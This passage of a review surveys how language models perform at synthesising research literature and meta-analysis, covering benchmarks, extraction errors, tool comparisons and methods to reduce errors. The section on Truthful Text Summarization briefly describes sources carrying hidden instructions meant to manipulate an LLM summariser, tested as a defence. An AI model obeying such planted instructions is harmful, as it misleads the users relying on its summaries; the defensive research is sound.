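The collection contained about 19.5 of the reviewers' studies for each test question, so even the longest lists were too short. In reports by the three single-prompt systems that listed any studies, the reviewers had included 78% to 87% of the listed studies. Taking the first 12 search results would have found 42% of the reviewers' studies, but only 40% of the results would have been correct. The models therefore selected eligible studies much more accurately than the search engine, but left many out.

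Xie and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4 only the studies that the reviewers had included. It still listed 48.0% of them, compared with 48.4% in the ordinary test, so difficulty in finding the studies can't explain the short lists. The average precision was 90.7%, although the model had no wrong studies to choose from. This would happen if 8 of the 86 reports listed no studies and the other 78 listed only correct ones.

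The instructions set no limit on the number of studies. GPT-5.4 may have rejected eligible studies because their abstracts didn't show that they met the criteria, or it may have listed only the ones it ranked as most important. A model could easily miss a conflict if it wrongly rejected half the studies, but it could still reach the right conclusion if it used them all and named only half. Xie and colleagues report only the lists for this test, so we can't tell whether the conclusions improved.

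### Positive, negative or mixed

In the main test, the systems' conclusions matched the published ones in 51% to 62% of cases. A language model classified each conclusion as positive, negative or mixed, and human annotators agreed with 91.2% of its comparisons between reports. With only 86 reviews, each percentage has a standard error of about five points, so most of the differences between systems could be due to chance.

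A score of 62% is hard to judge without knowing how common each label is. If the three labels were equally common, guessing would score 33%, but if 60% of the published conclusions were positive, a program that always answered "positive" would score 60%.

Results from an earlier version of MetaSyn, with 88 test reviews, offer a partial check. With GPT-5, 80.7% of ProtoMA's conclusions were "mixed", and at most 31.8% of all its conclusions matched the published label. At most about 51% of the published conclusions can therefore have been mixed, so always answering "mixed" would have scored no higher than that. These figures don't show what always answering "positive" would have scored.

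Many of ProtoMA's conclusions counted as mixed because they were cautious. Xie and colleagues give the example "the direction appears to favor X, but certainty is very low", which would summarise some sets of trials well. Without ProtoMA's procedure, GPT-5 wrote fewer mixed conclusions and scored 50% to 52%. A developer who relied on this score could choose a system that hedges too little.

Systems that listed more of the reviewers' studies didn't reliably match the published conclusions more often. When GPT-Researcher had to devise its own criteria for including studies, it listed 36% of the reviewers' studies instead of 30%, and its conclusions matched in 60.5% of cases instead of 52.3%. But GPT-5.4 with a single prompt listed 48% and matched in 55.8%. Each of these differences amounts to a few reviews. A system can evidently match the published label while citing only about a third of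 the reviewers' studies, either because a few studies were enough or because it guessed the usual answer.

### Extracting results from the papers

For a meta-analysis, a reviewer has to record each result with its group of participants, outcome and statistical method. Attaching a number to the wrong result can change the conclusion, even if every number is correct. Tan and D'Souza (2026), in *Diagnosing Structural Failures in LLM-Based Evidence Extraction for Meta-Analysis*, tested GPT-5.2 and an open model, Qwen3-VL, on this extraction task.

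The evaluation used 52 papers from five fields, including medicine, agriculture and civil engineering. Most of the studies measured associations, for example between compassion and burnout, rather than testing treatments. An expert had recorded 1,147 effect sizes from the papers. The models first extracted single facts, then increasingly complete records of the results. The table gives average F1 scores for the two models, with papers supplied either separately or together.

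| Information to extract | F1 |
|---|---|
| Country | 0.72 |
| Sample size | 0.70 |
| Variables studied | 0.44 |
| Population | 0.35 |
| Predictor and outcome, correctly paired | 0.26 |
| The same pair with its statistical method | 0.21 |
| The same with its effect size and any conditions | 0.00 |

The models could often find individual facts but had trouble connecting them. In the tasks that required pairs, 15.5% of the incorrect records reversed the predictor and outcome, as if a study of whether compassion reduces burnout had tested whether burnout reduces compassion. When the models also had to give a method or effect size, 21.6% of the incorrect records combined a genuine pair of variables with a method, effect size or condition from another analysis in the paper.

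The altered heart-attack trials show how much such a mistake can change the pooled result. Their risk ratios are 0.50, 1.30 and 0.80, and the fixed-effect estimate is 0.79. If a model swaps the standard errors of trials 1 and 3, trial 1 gets 62.6% of the weight instead of 19.8%, and the pooled risk ratio falls to 0.65. The drug then appears to prevent about a third of heart attacks instead of a fifth. The swapped numbers all come from the trials, so a search for invented figures would miss the error.

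Small omissions also caused errors in calculations across papers. The models extracted sample sizes fairly well, but they correctly counted the studies with more than 100 participants in only 20% of attempts. They had no calculator or code, though neither would have fixed a missing or wrong sample size.

Supplying the papers one at a time rather than all together raised Qwen3-VL's average score from 0.18 to 0.35 and GPT-5.2's from 0.24 to 0.28. However, GPT-5.2 was better at extracting simple facts, such as the country and sample size, from the combined input.

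The zero in the last row of the table calls for caution. Tan and D'Souza also report that models reading papers separately recovered 45% of the complete records in papers with one to five results and 32% in papers with 31 or more. Those figures can't be right if the F1 score is zero, unless the researchers used a looser standard for them. The input for each field was also reportedly about 20,000 tokens, or around 2,000 per paper, which is very short for a full article with tables. If that is accurate, the models may not have received complete papers.

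A single expert made all the reference records, and nobody checked them for consistency, so the overall pattern is more believable than the exact scores. Reversing the variables matters less for a simple correlation, which is the same in both directions, than for a regression. In a treatment trial, the treatment is usually obvious, so reversals should be rarer, but mixing up outcomes or time points would still be a risk.

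Models do much better when the questions are specific and each paper has one answer to each. Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), cited by Al Kalbani and colleagues, found that GPT-4 Turbo answered eight questions about weather-modelling papers with 86% to 98% accuracy. This is good evidence that even an older model can extract some kinds of information reliably, but not that a model can reconstruct dozens of related results from one paper.

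### A review of 102 weather papers

Al Kalbani and colleagues had experts assess complete syntheses by three current tools: Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, and Google's NotebookLM. A published review had covered 102 papers mentioning the "Spanish plume", and the tools synthesised the same papers without access to the review. The prompt set out ten themes, including areas of agreement and disagreement, and required a source and page number for every claim.

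Two experts rated each synthesis from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written it. Reviewer A was the lead author of the published review, and reviewer B was an expert on severe storms who hadn't worked on it.

| Tool | Reviewer A: veracity | Reviewer A: insight | Reviewer B: veracity | Reviewer B: insight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotebookLM | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Codex | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
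| Claude Code | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 2.5 |

Both reviewers rated veracity above insight for every tool, although reviewer A rated the two almost equally for Claude Code. Reviewer B described the output as "just a summary without any insights". The syntheses mostly reported what the papers said, with less analysis of what they meant together.

All three tools overstated how much the papers agreed. The prompt included an instruction not to call anything a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it, but NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus". Reviewer A noticed that all three used unusually strong and confident language in the section on agreement. The request for areas of agreement may have encouraged this, since a tool that found little agreement would have had little to write.

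One synthesis also repeated an error from several of the papers, describing the Spanish plume as a warm, moist layer. The original 1968 definition, which was also in the collection, describes warm, dry air above a moist layer. Tracing the term to its origin could have prevented the error, as could reporting that authors use the term differently, which was one of the ten themes.

Such errors may arise partly because the tools have difficulty judging the importance of a source. If they can't distinguish a careful study from a passing remark, they may treat the repetition of a claim as evidence for it. In a separate task, they classified each paper by whether it discussed the plume substantially or mentioned it in passing. All three recognised the 18 substantial papers, but Claude Code also labelled 34 of the 84 passing mentions as substantial, NotebookLM 65 and Codex 66.

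**Quotations.** The tools also had to support each classification with a quotation, which the researchers checked against the papers by computer.

| Tool | Quotations given | Word for word | On the page cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Code | 101 | 101 | 98 |
| NotebookLM | 101 | 94 | 42 |

NotebookLM changed or dropped words in seven quotations. In its synthesis, it used only two direct quotations, and both had errors. It attributed one to a 2024 paper, but the quotation came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. The other had the wrong page number. Codex used no direct quotations in its synthesis. Claude Code used many. Reviewer A checked quotations in the first two of its ten themes and found them all accurate.

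Codex and Claude Code are good at quoting papers accurately, which makes their work easier to check. But both tools also misclassified many papers that they had quoted perfectly, so a correct quotation does not show that the tool understood what the paper contributes.

Codex and Claude Code also did well at proposing future research. They suggested several topics close to those in the published review, such as tracing the origin of the air and studying plumes that produce no storms. NotebookLM mostly repeated research gaps identified in the papers. All three also went off topic into wider subjects, such as modelling small-scale cloud processes.

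The study can't establish which tool is best. It covers one topic, and each tool wrote one synthesis, so another run might have given different results. The two reviewers also gave the same rating only 24% of the time, and reviewer A's ratings were 0.94 points higher on average. Reviewer A ranked Claude Code first and Codex last, while reviewer B ranked Codex first.

The prompt may also have lowered the ratings for insight, because its rules discouraged unsupported statements without rewarding well-supported interpretation. It also gave the tools some help, because four of the ten themes came from concerns already raised in the published review. Al Kalbani and colleagues tested only general-purpose tools, so their results don't cover specialised systems such as OpenScholar, which Asai and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026.

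A separate test covered searching for papers. At first, none of the five tools found more than 42 of the 102 papers. After the researchers logged in to a university library, Codex went from 42 papers to 82, and Claude Code from 15 to 79. An AI-written review may therefore omit a paper because the tool lacked subscription access rather than because it misjudged the paper's relevance.

### When the published review isn't the right answer

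A system and a team of reviewers may reach different conclusions because they have different evidence. In the earlier version of MetaSyn, the test reviews included 28.9 studies on average, but the collection contained only 19.2 of them. The reviewers had also searched other databases and trial registers. If the missing studies include most of the negative results, a system could summarise its sources correctly and still disagree with the review.

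The review may also be out of date. Xie and colleagues examined the top 20 search results for each test question before filtering by date. Of the 1,135 results that the reviewers hadn't included, 627 had appeared in a later year than the reviewers' search. A system that used one of these studies would lose marks for departing from the reviewers' list, even if the new study improved the answer. That penalty is fair when the test instructions specify the search dates, but not when judging how useful the summary would be to a doctor today.

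Some MedEvidence labels depend on how the reviewers interpreted uncertainty. Suppose a review reports a risk ratio of 0.80 with an interval of 0.58 to 1.09, as in trial 1 of the original heart-attack example, and describes this as "no difference". A model that answered "uncertain effect" would be right, because the interval includes a large benefit, but MedEvidence would mark it wrong. Such labels could explain some of the 38% of questions that DeepSeek V3 missed, but there is no reason to think they explain most of them.

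Experts who read the same paper also disagree. In the study of breast cancer and the virus, the three experts each chose a different answer to 26 of 336 multiple-choice questions. In four cases, one expert thought a paper's findings supported a criterion for the virus causing cancer and another thought they refuted it. When the experts rated papers on numerical scales, all three gave different ratings in 19 of 96 cases, although most of these differences were small.

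A fair target for a model may therefore be below 100%. If two expert teams reading the same studies agreed on 80% of MedEvidence answers, DeepSeek V3's 62% would be closer to expert performance than it seems, but if they agreed on 95%, the gap would be large. Giving the questions to a second team would measure this agreement and show which answers depend on judgement.

A model can match a published review without synthesising the studies well. The MedEvidence reviews appeared between 2014 and April 2024, so their conclusions may have been in the models' training data. Al Kalbani and colleagues couldn't rule out that their tools had learned from the Spanish plume review, which was published more than a year before the test.

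Comparing numbers can be more informative than comparing labels. *AutoSynthesis* (2026) describes a system for automated meta-analysis whose main benchmark is a published analysis of 12 effect sizes from 17,422 participants. The researchers compare the system's pooled effect and confidence interval with the published ones, so they can detect when the system gets the direction of the effect right but its size or certainty wrong. One of the researchers also led the original review and can explain where the system made a different decision. This researcher may favour the original choices, but a specific explanation lets other experts judge whether the system made a mistake.

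## Trials of methods meant to reduce errors

Researchers have tried to reduce these errors by choosing among several drafts, editing the finished summary, changing how the model generates text, and changing which sources it receives. Most tests used news, film reviews or single clinical trials, so their results may not apply to sets of clinical trials with conflicting findings.

### Writing several summaries and keeping one

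A model that draws the wrong conclusion from ten trials may draw the right one on another attempt. DeYoung and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure:

1. The model writes five candidate summaries. For the fine-tuned models, the program penalised candidates that resembled each other. For GPT-4, it simply took five samples.
2. A separate program reads the sources and estimates what the summary ought to conclude.
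3. Another program reads the conclusion of each candidate and keeps one that matches the estimate. In the medical test, if no candidate matches, the system abstains and gives no summary.

The table compares the selected summaries with the models' ordinary ones. The film columns give the correlation with the critics' verdict, and the medical columns give F1 for whether the summary reports a significant effect.

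| Model | Films: ordinary | Films: selected | Medicine: ordinary | Medicine: selected | Medical reviews with no summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.900 | 0.924 | 0.628 | 0.653 | 45% |
| PRIMERA | 0.780 | 0.880 | 0.526 | 0.617 | 28% |
| Pegasus | 0.730 | 0.835 | 0.568 | 0.633 | 36% |
| T5-Small | 0.669 | 0.846 | 0.540 | 0.592 | 21% |

The film results are good, but the program that scored the summaries had also helped select them. Two of the researchers therefore compared 100 pairs of PRIMERA's summaries without knowing which was which, and they significantly preferred the tone of the selected ones. The pairs came from the 20% of films where the two summaries differed most, so the typical improvement is smaller.

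The medical gains are less convincing. The F1 for selected summaries covers only the reviews that got a summary, which may have been the easier ones. GPT-4's accuracy was 64.0% both before and after selection, even though it abstained on almost half of the reviews. Pegasus's accuracy fell from 71.4% to 67.6%.

The method also depends on the outside estimate of the right answer. For the medical reviews, DeYoung and colleagues made this estimate by vote counting, labelling each trial as statistically significant or not and taking the majority label. Two of the three original heart-attack trials are non-significant, so the procedure would reject a summary that correctly reported a benefit and keep one that did not report it.

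A proper meta-analysis would give a better estimate, but selection would still fail for some reviews. When DeYoung and colleagues used the published meta-analysis result as the target, GPT-4 had no matching candidate for 41% of reviews, and the other models had none for 12% to 25%. The classifier is weak, so it must have misclassified some summaries that did match. But selection can't help when no candidate has the right conclusion, and anyone who already has the pooled result could give it to the model.

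### Deleting parts of a finished summary

Belem and colleagues tried four simple filters on bulleted summaries that GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2 wrote of two documents. One kept only the first five bullets. The other three used an LLM to remove bullets that were off topic, repeated an earlier bullet or merely restated the topic. The table shows the change in F1 in percentage points. F1 falls if a filter removes too many correct bullets.

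| Filter | News | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| First five bullets only | +0.4 to +2.5 | +1.5 to +2.3 |
| Remove off-topic bullets | −2.6 to −1.5 | +0.4 to +0.9 |
| Remove restatements of the topic | −1.2 to −0.9 | −0.5 to −0.1 |
| Remove repeated bullets | −1.0 to −0.3 | −0.1 to +0.5 |

No filter changed F1 by as much as 3 points. Filtering reduced the hallucinated share by at most 7 points and relevant content by up to 6. Belem and colleagues suspect that the LLM classified bullets poorly, and that many bullets mixed useful and redundant information, which keeping or deleting whole bullets could not separate.

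None of the filters checked a bullet against the source documents, so the experiment provides little evidence about filters that do. The most successful one worked because errors were more common late in the summaries. It could easily cut off the overall conclusion of a summary of trials. Filters also cannot restore a contrary trial that the model left out.

### Tying each sentence to a source before writing

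*Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) presents CAMS, a system that finds supporting passages before it writes the summary, whereas many systems write first and look for citations afterwards. An LLM splits each document into atomic claims and copies out the words that support each one. A program then searches the document for those words and discards the claim if they are missing. It groups equivalent claims from different documents, marks contradictions, and selects which groups to include. The LLM writes sentences from the selected claims, and every sentence must end with the labels of the claims it uses. Finally, an NLI model checks each sentence against the cited passages, and the system repairs or deletes the sentences that fail.

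According to Guan, this design guarantees that every sentence has a citation leading to a real passage, however badly the models perform. It encourages, but does not guarantee, that the passage supports the sentence, because the LLM can misread the passage or the program can group claims that differ. For example, a program that compares meanings rates "30 killed" and "47 killed" as very similar. Without an entailment check before merging, the share of correctly grouped pairs fell from 90% to 71%.

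The baselines were an LLM prompted to cite passages as it wrote, and Attribute First, an earlier method that selects source passages before writing. All the tests used news articles.

| | Prompted LLM | Attribute First | CAMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that people judged fully supported | 68% | 82% | 89% |
| Conflicts between sources that the summary reported | 18% | 22% | 61% |
| Time for a person to check one claim | 31 seconds | 14 seconds | 9 seconds |

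CAMS costs about eight times as much as a single LLM call and adds 65 seconds per summary, but its summaries are faster to check, and a reader who checks three claims saves that much time. The faster checking comes mostly from shorter citations, since Attribute First had already cut checking time by more than half.

Grouping claims across documents had a larger effect than the order of writing and citing. Guan tested the order with a version that kept the same claims but added the citations after writing. Its citation precision was 79%, compared with 84% for the full system, and 11% of its sentences had no citation. For facts supported by several documents, CAMS found 64% of the supporting sources with grouping and 31% without it.

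In *TRACSUM*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) found a clearer benefit from citing first. They used 500 abstracts of melanoma trials, with short summaries of seven aspects of each trial, such as its participants and side effects. Their system first picks out the relevant sentences, then summarises them with the full abstract as background. They compared it with a version that wrote the summary first and another that produced the summary and citations together.

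| Order | Claims: recall | Claims: precision | Citations: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find sentences, then write | 79.8 | 67.2 | 74.8 |
| Both together | 80.1 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Write, then find sentences | 81.2 | 58.1 | 64.1 |

Finding the sentences first made the summaries more precise and barely reduced their coverage. The full abstract was important, because recall was only 67.1 when the model saw the selected sentences alone. Guan's comparison kept the selected content the same and moved only the citations. In *TRACSUM*, the order also changed what the model focused on when it wrote, which may explain the larger effect.

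Precision here means agreement with a reference summary that Mistral Large drafted and people revised where necessary, so a true but unrequested detail counts as an error. Outcomes matter most in a summary of several trials, but the system did worst on them, with an F1 of 54 for claims and 50 for citations, because the relevant results are often spread over many sentences.

Newer models cite sentences well but are less reliable at finding the exact words that support a claim. In *MAPLE*, which covers single trials, the best of eleven LLMs had an F1 of 90.9% for cited sentences, while the models' scores for supporting phrases ranged from 66.1% to 84.5%.

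### Why a correct citation doesn't show balance

A summary of the light therapy trials could correctly cite trial A for longer sleep and trial C for fewer mistakes. A careful reader could check both citations without opening trial B or looking up trial C's result for sleep.

A citation connects a sentence to the evidence for it, but balance depends on the evidence the summary doesn't cite. Human evaluation often fails to test for balance too. *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights* (2023), a study of news summaries, told annotators to accept a sentence if at least one article supported it. To test for balance, an evaluator has to start from each trial and ask whether the summary gives its result appropriate weight.

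CAMS partly does this by looking for contradictions. But Guan counts a conflict only when two documents give incompatible values for the same feature of the same event, such as two death tolls for one accident. Trials are separate events, so a risk ratio of 0.50 in one and 1.30 in another can both be accurate, and a contradiction detector may not connect them.

The final check could remove good synthesis, since an NLI model would probably classify a pooled result as not entailed by the cited passages. CAMS also treats a claim as more important when more documents contain it, so it would favour a result reported in several articles about one trial. CAMS might produce accurate sentences but a poor overall conclusion if it were used on clinical trials without changes.

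### Calculating the result outside the model

Another approach is to have the model extract each trial's result into a table, pool the results with an ordinary program, and use the model again only to put the answer into words. The idea predates current LLMs. DeYoung and colleagues mention a 2021 health and nutrition system by Shah and others that extracted relations from papers, used hand-written rules to combine them, and then generated a sentence.

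*AutoSynthesis* applies this approach to a full meta-analysis. Its LLM agents search for papers, screen them and extract the data. The system then calculates effect sizes and a random-effects average, tests for publication bias, and assesses each study's risk of bias. Choosing between "reduces" and "may reduce" in a summary requires these last two checks.

The calculation itself is easy to get right. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* reproduces a Cochrane review's analysis of two trials of the cholera vaccine Shanchol.

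| Trial | Logarithm of risk ratio | Standard error | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhattacharya 2013 | −1.43 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| Qadri 2015 | −0.60 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Pooled, random effects | | | 0.36 (0.16 to 0.81) |

The vaccine helped in both trials, but by very different amounts (*I*² = 95%). Given these figures, a model could write that the vaccine reduced the risk by about two thirds on average, but that the size of the benefit is uncertain. A program could then check the wording against the numbers, which the usual measures of faithfulness cannot do.

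Extraction is the weak point, and some extraction errors change the result much more than others. If the model swaps the two standard errors, the pooled risk ratio stays at 0.36 and the interval barely changes. If it drops the minus sign from −0.60, the program returns 0.66, with an interval of 0.09 to 4.82, and the result no longer shows a clear benefit. Yet the swap would add at least as much to a count of extraction errors as the missing sign.

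The best test is therefore to run the analysis on the extracted data and see whether the conclusion still holds. *Can Generative AI Automate Data Extraction for Meta-Analysis?* (2026) does this with research on intercropping (growing two or more crops together). It used four open models to extract data in three ways, then fitted the original study's regression to each of the 12 resulting datasets.

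They did not give the program the correct outcome values, but they did tell it which results came from the same experiment. This is substantial help, because Tan and D'Souza found that models are much better at finding individual facts than at connecting them. A system working alone would also have to group the results correctly.

*MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) is designed to address the mix-ups that Tan and D'Souza observed. It keeps each result attached to its study, comparison, population, outcome, time point and analysis conditions at every stage. An LLM makes the judgements that require reading the paper, while programs apply fixed rules, do the calculations and verify the sources. If the LLM assigns a result to the wrong outcome at the start, however, the error will still enter the calculations, even if the result is well documented.

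The system also needs the full paper when an abstract gives no estimate, and the program must be able to return "do not pool" for trials that differ too much to average.

### Trusting sources that agree informatively

The methods so far assume that the sources are reliable enough to summarise. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, propose removing unreliable sources before writing the summary. Their method, Truthful Text Summarization, is for web searches, where some pages contain false information or hidden instructions meant to manipulate the LLM.

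The program divides the sources into two random groups, summarises each group and splits the summaries into claims. It then judges each source on the claims from the other group, so that no source can influence its own test. An LLM records whether the source supports each claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it. For each pair of sources, the score is:

score = agreement on the same claim − agreement on two different claims

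The subtraction removes agreement unrelated to the facts. A source that contradicts everything sometimes agrees with another source, but it agrees just as often when the program compares their answers to unrelated claims, so its score averages zero. The program averages each source's scores, drops any source whose average is below 0.06 and writes a new summary from the rest.

Under the paper's assumptions, the expected score for two sources is:

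2π(1 − π) × α₁α₂ × η₁η₂

Here π is the share of claims that are true and α is the share that a source addresses. The source's informativeness, η, is the probability that the source supports a true claim minus the probability that it supports a false one.

Misreporting lowers η, so a source gets its highest expected score by being honest. A source's payoff is a place in the summary, minus the effort of checking the facts. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with enough claims, careful and honest writing pays off at least as well as any other strategy, and better than writing without regard to the evidence.

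The proof assumes that the other sources are informative on average and that sources make their mistakes independently. With a threshold of 0.06, the paper's bound requires at least about 3,700 claims to guarantee that an uninformative source has less than a 5% chance of being included. The bound is cautious, so the method may work with far fewer claims, but only experiments can show whether it does.

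In those experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote seven sources for each question. Five were correct and two were false, and one of the false sources contained hidden instructions. A smaller Gemini model wrote the summaries. The table shows the share of summaries with the correct answer.

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Keep only claims that most sources support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
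| Truthful Text Summarization | 72.3% | 77.1% |

These are large gains for about $0.07 per question. The method also gave scores near zero to four added sources that contradicted every claim, whereas scoring by majority agreement rewarded them. However, the reliable sources were paraphrases of one reference answer, so they agreed by design. The equivalent in clinical research would be five articles about the same patients. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that near-duplicates break the assumption that sources are independent, and they recommend removing them first.

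**The program could remove a correct study that disagrees with the majority.** Jiang and colleagues say that when ten sources assert one thing and one asserts the opposite, agreement between sources gives no reason to prefer the one. A source doesn't lose points for findings the others never mention, and a dissenting trial could be kept if it agreed with the rest on enough other claims. But if it disagreed on most outcomes, the program would remove the whole trial.

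That could easily happen to the best study. In the original heart-attack example, an LLM might classify trials 1 and 2 as contradicting the claim that the drug works, leaving trial 3, the most precise, in the minority. Deeks and colleagues warn reviewers against removing a trial because its result is unusual.

Jiang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to reputable sources, and a reviewer could weight by precision or risk of bias instead. But their formula applies the weights to the sources a trial is compared with, so a large, careful trial that disagreed with ten small ones would lower the small trials' scores without raising its own.

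The threshold could also exclude accurate trials that agree. If 90% of the claims are true and each abstract addresses half of them, two perfectly accurate sources have an expected score of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.045, below the 0.06 threshold. Jiang and colleagues expect users to adjust the threshold by subject, and anyone applying the method to trials would have to do so.

### Adding related papers from a knowledge graph

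*Faithful by Design* (Williams, 2026) tested whether related literature helps a model summarise a clinical trial accurately. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each summarised 200 registered trials for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries in total. The models then repeated the task with ten related abstracts in the prompt. The search for these abstracts ranked them by similarity to the trial and favoured those that shared a drug or disease with it in a knowledge graph, a database of links between papers and medical terms.

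An NLI model compared every sentence with the trial's record. The average probability of entailment rose by 0.0125, and the share of sentences counted as supported rose by 0.0130. Both gains were highly significant (P < 0.0001), but the second is only about one more supported sentence in every 77. With 1,800 pairs of summaries, even a tiny difference can be significant. The P values are also too small, because they were calculated as if nine summaries of the same trial were independent.

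The NLI scores missed the most common problem, unsupported claims. One person rated 51 of the original summaries, and unsupported claims got the worst average, 1.55 on a scale where 3 is best. The NLI scores had almost no correlation with those ratings (−0.06). Nobody rated the new summaries, so the extra abstracts could have increased the number of unsupported claims without affecting the result. This is a real risk because the abstracts contain plausible facts that aren't in the trial's record.

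Williams didn't test ordinary search without the graph, so the study can't show whether the graph helped. The graph stopped at December 2020 and had entries for only 56.8% of the abstracts. An early version that relied on the graph alone found no papers for pembrolizumab, a widely used cancer drug.

### Which errors each method can reach

| Method | Errors it could reduce | Errors it leaves or adds | Main cost |
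|---|---|---|---|
| Select among drafts | wrong overall conclusion | wrong details; wrong conclusions if the estimate is wrong | no summary for up to 45% of reviews |
| Filter the summary | repetition, off-topic points | omissions and poor balance | loss of correct points |
| Write from cited claims | inventions, findings credited to the wrong study, some hidden conflicts | poor balance; may delete synthesis | about eight times the computation |
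| Extract and pool | wrong size, direction or certainty of the effect | results extracted wrongly or missing from the paper | full papers and careful checking |
| Drop sources that disagree | falsehoods from unreliable sources | may remove a correct minority study | about $0.07 per question |
| Add related papers | possibly a few unsupported sentences | may add facts from other studies | a search index |

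These methods could have had different effects on an error in GPT-3's summary of the felbamate trials, which called the drug effective and left out the trial that found no significant reduction in seizures. A filter would have had nothing to delete. Selecting among drafts by majority vote would have favoured the same conclusion, since two of the three abstracts were positive, and dropping sources that disagree might have removed the contrary trial. Writing from cited claims might have brought the conflict into the summary, and pooling would have shown how much the contrary trial changed the result. But the Cochrane reviewers also objected to the trials' methods, and only a system that assessed the risk of bias from the full papers could have included that objection.

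Cited claims and pooling correct different errors, so it makes sense to combine them. Each number in the calculation would come with the words it was taken from, so a person could check the few numbers that determine the result. Better conflict detection, such as Hossain and Karmaker achieved by fine-tuning, could help that person decide which numbers to check first.
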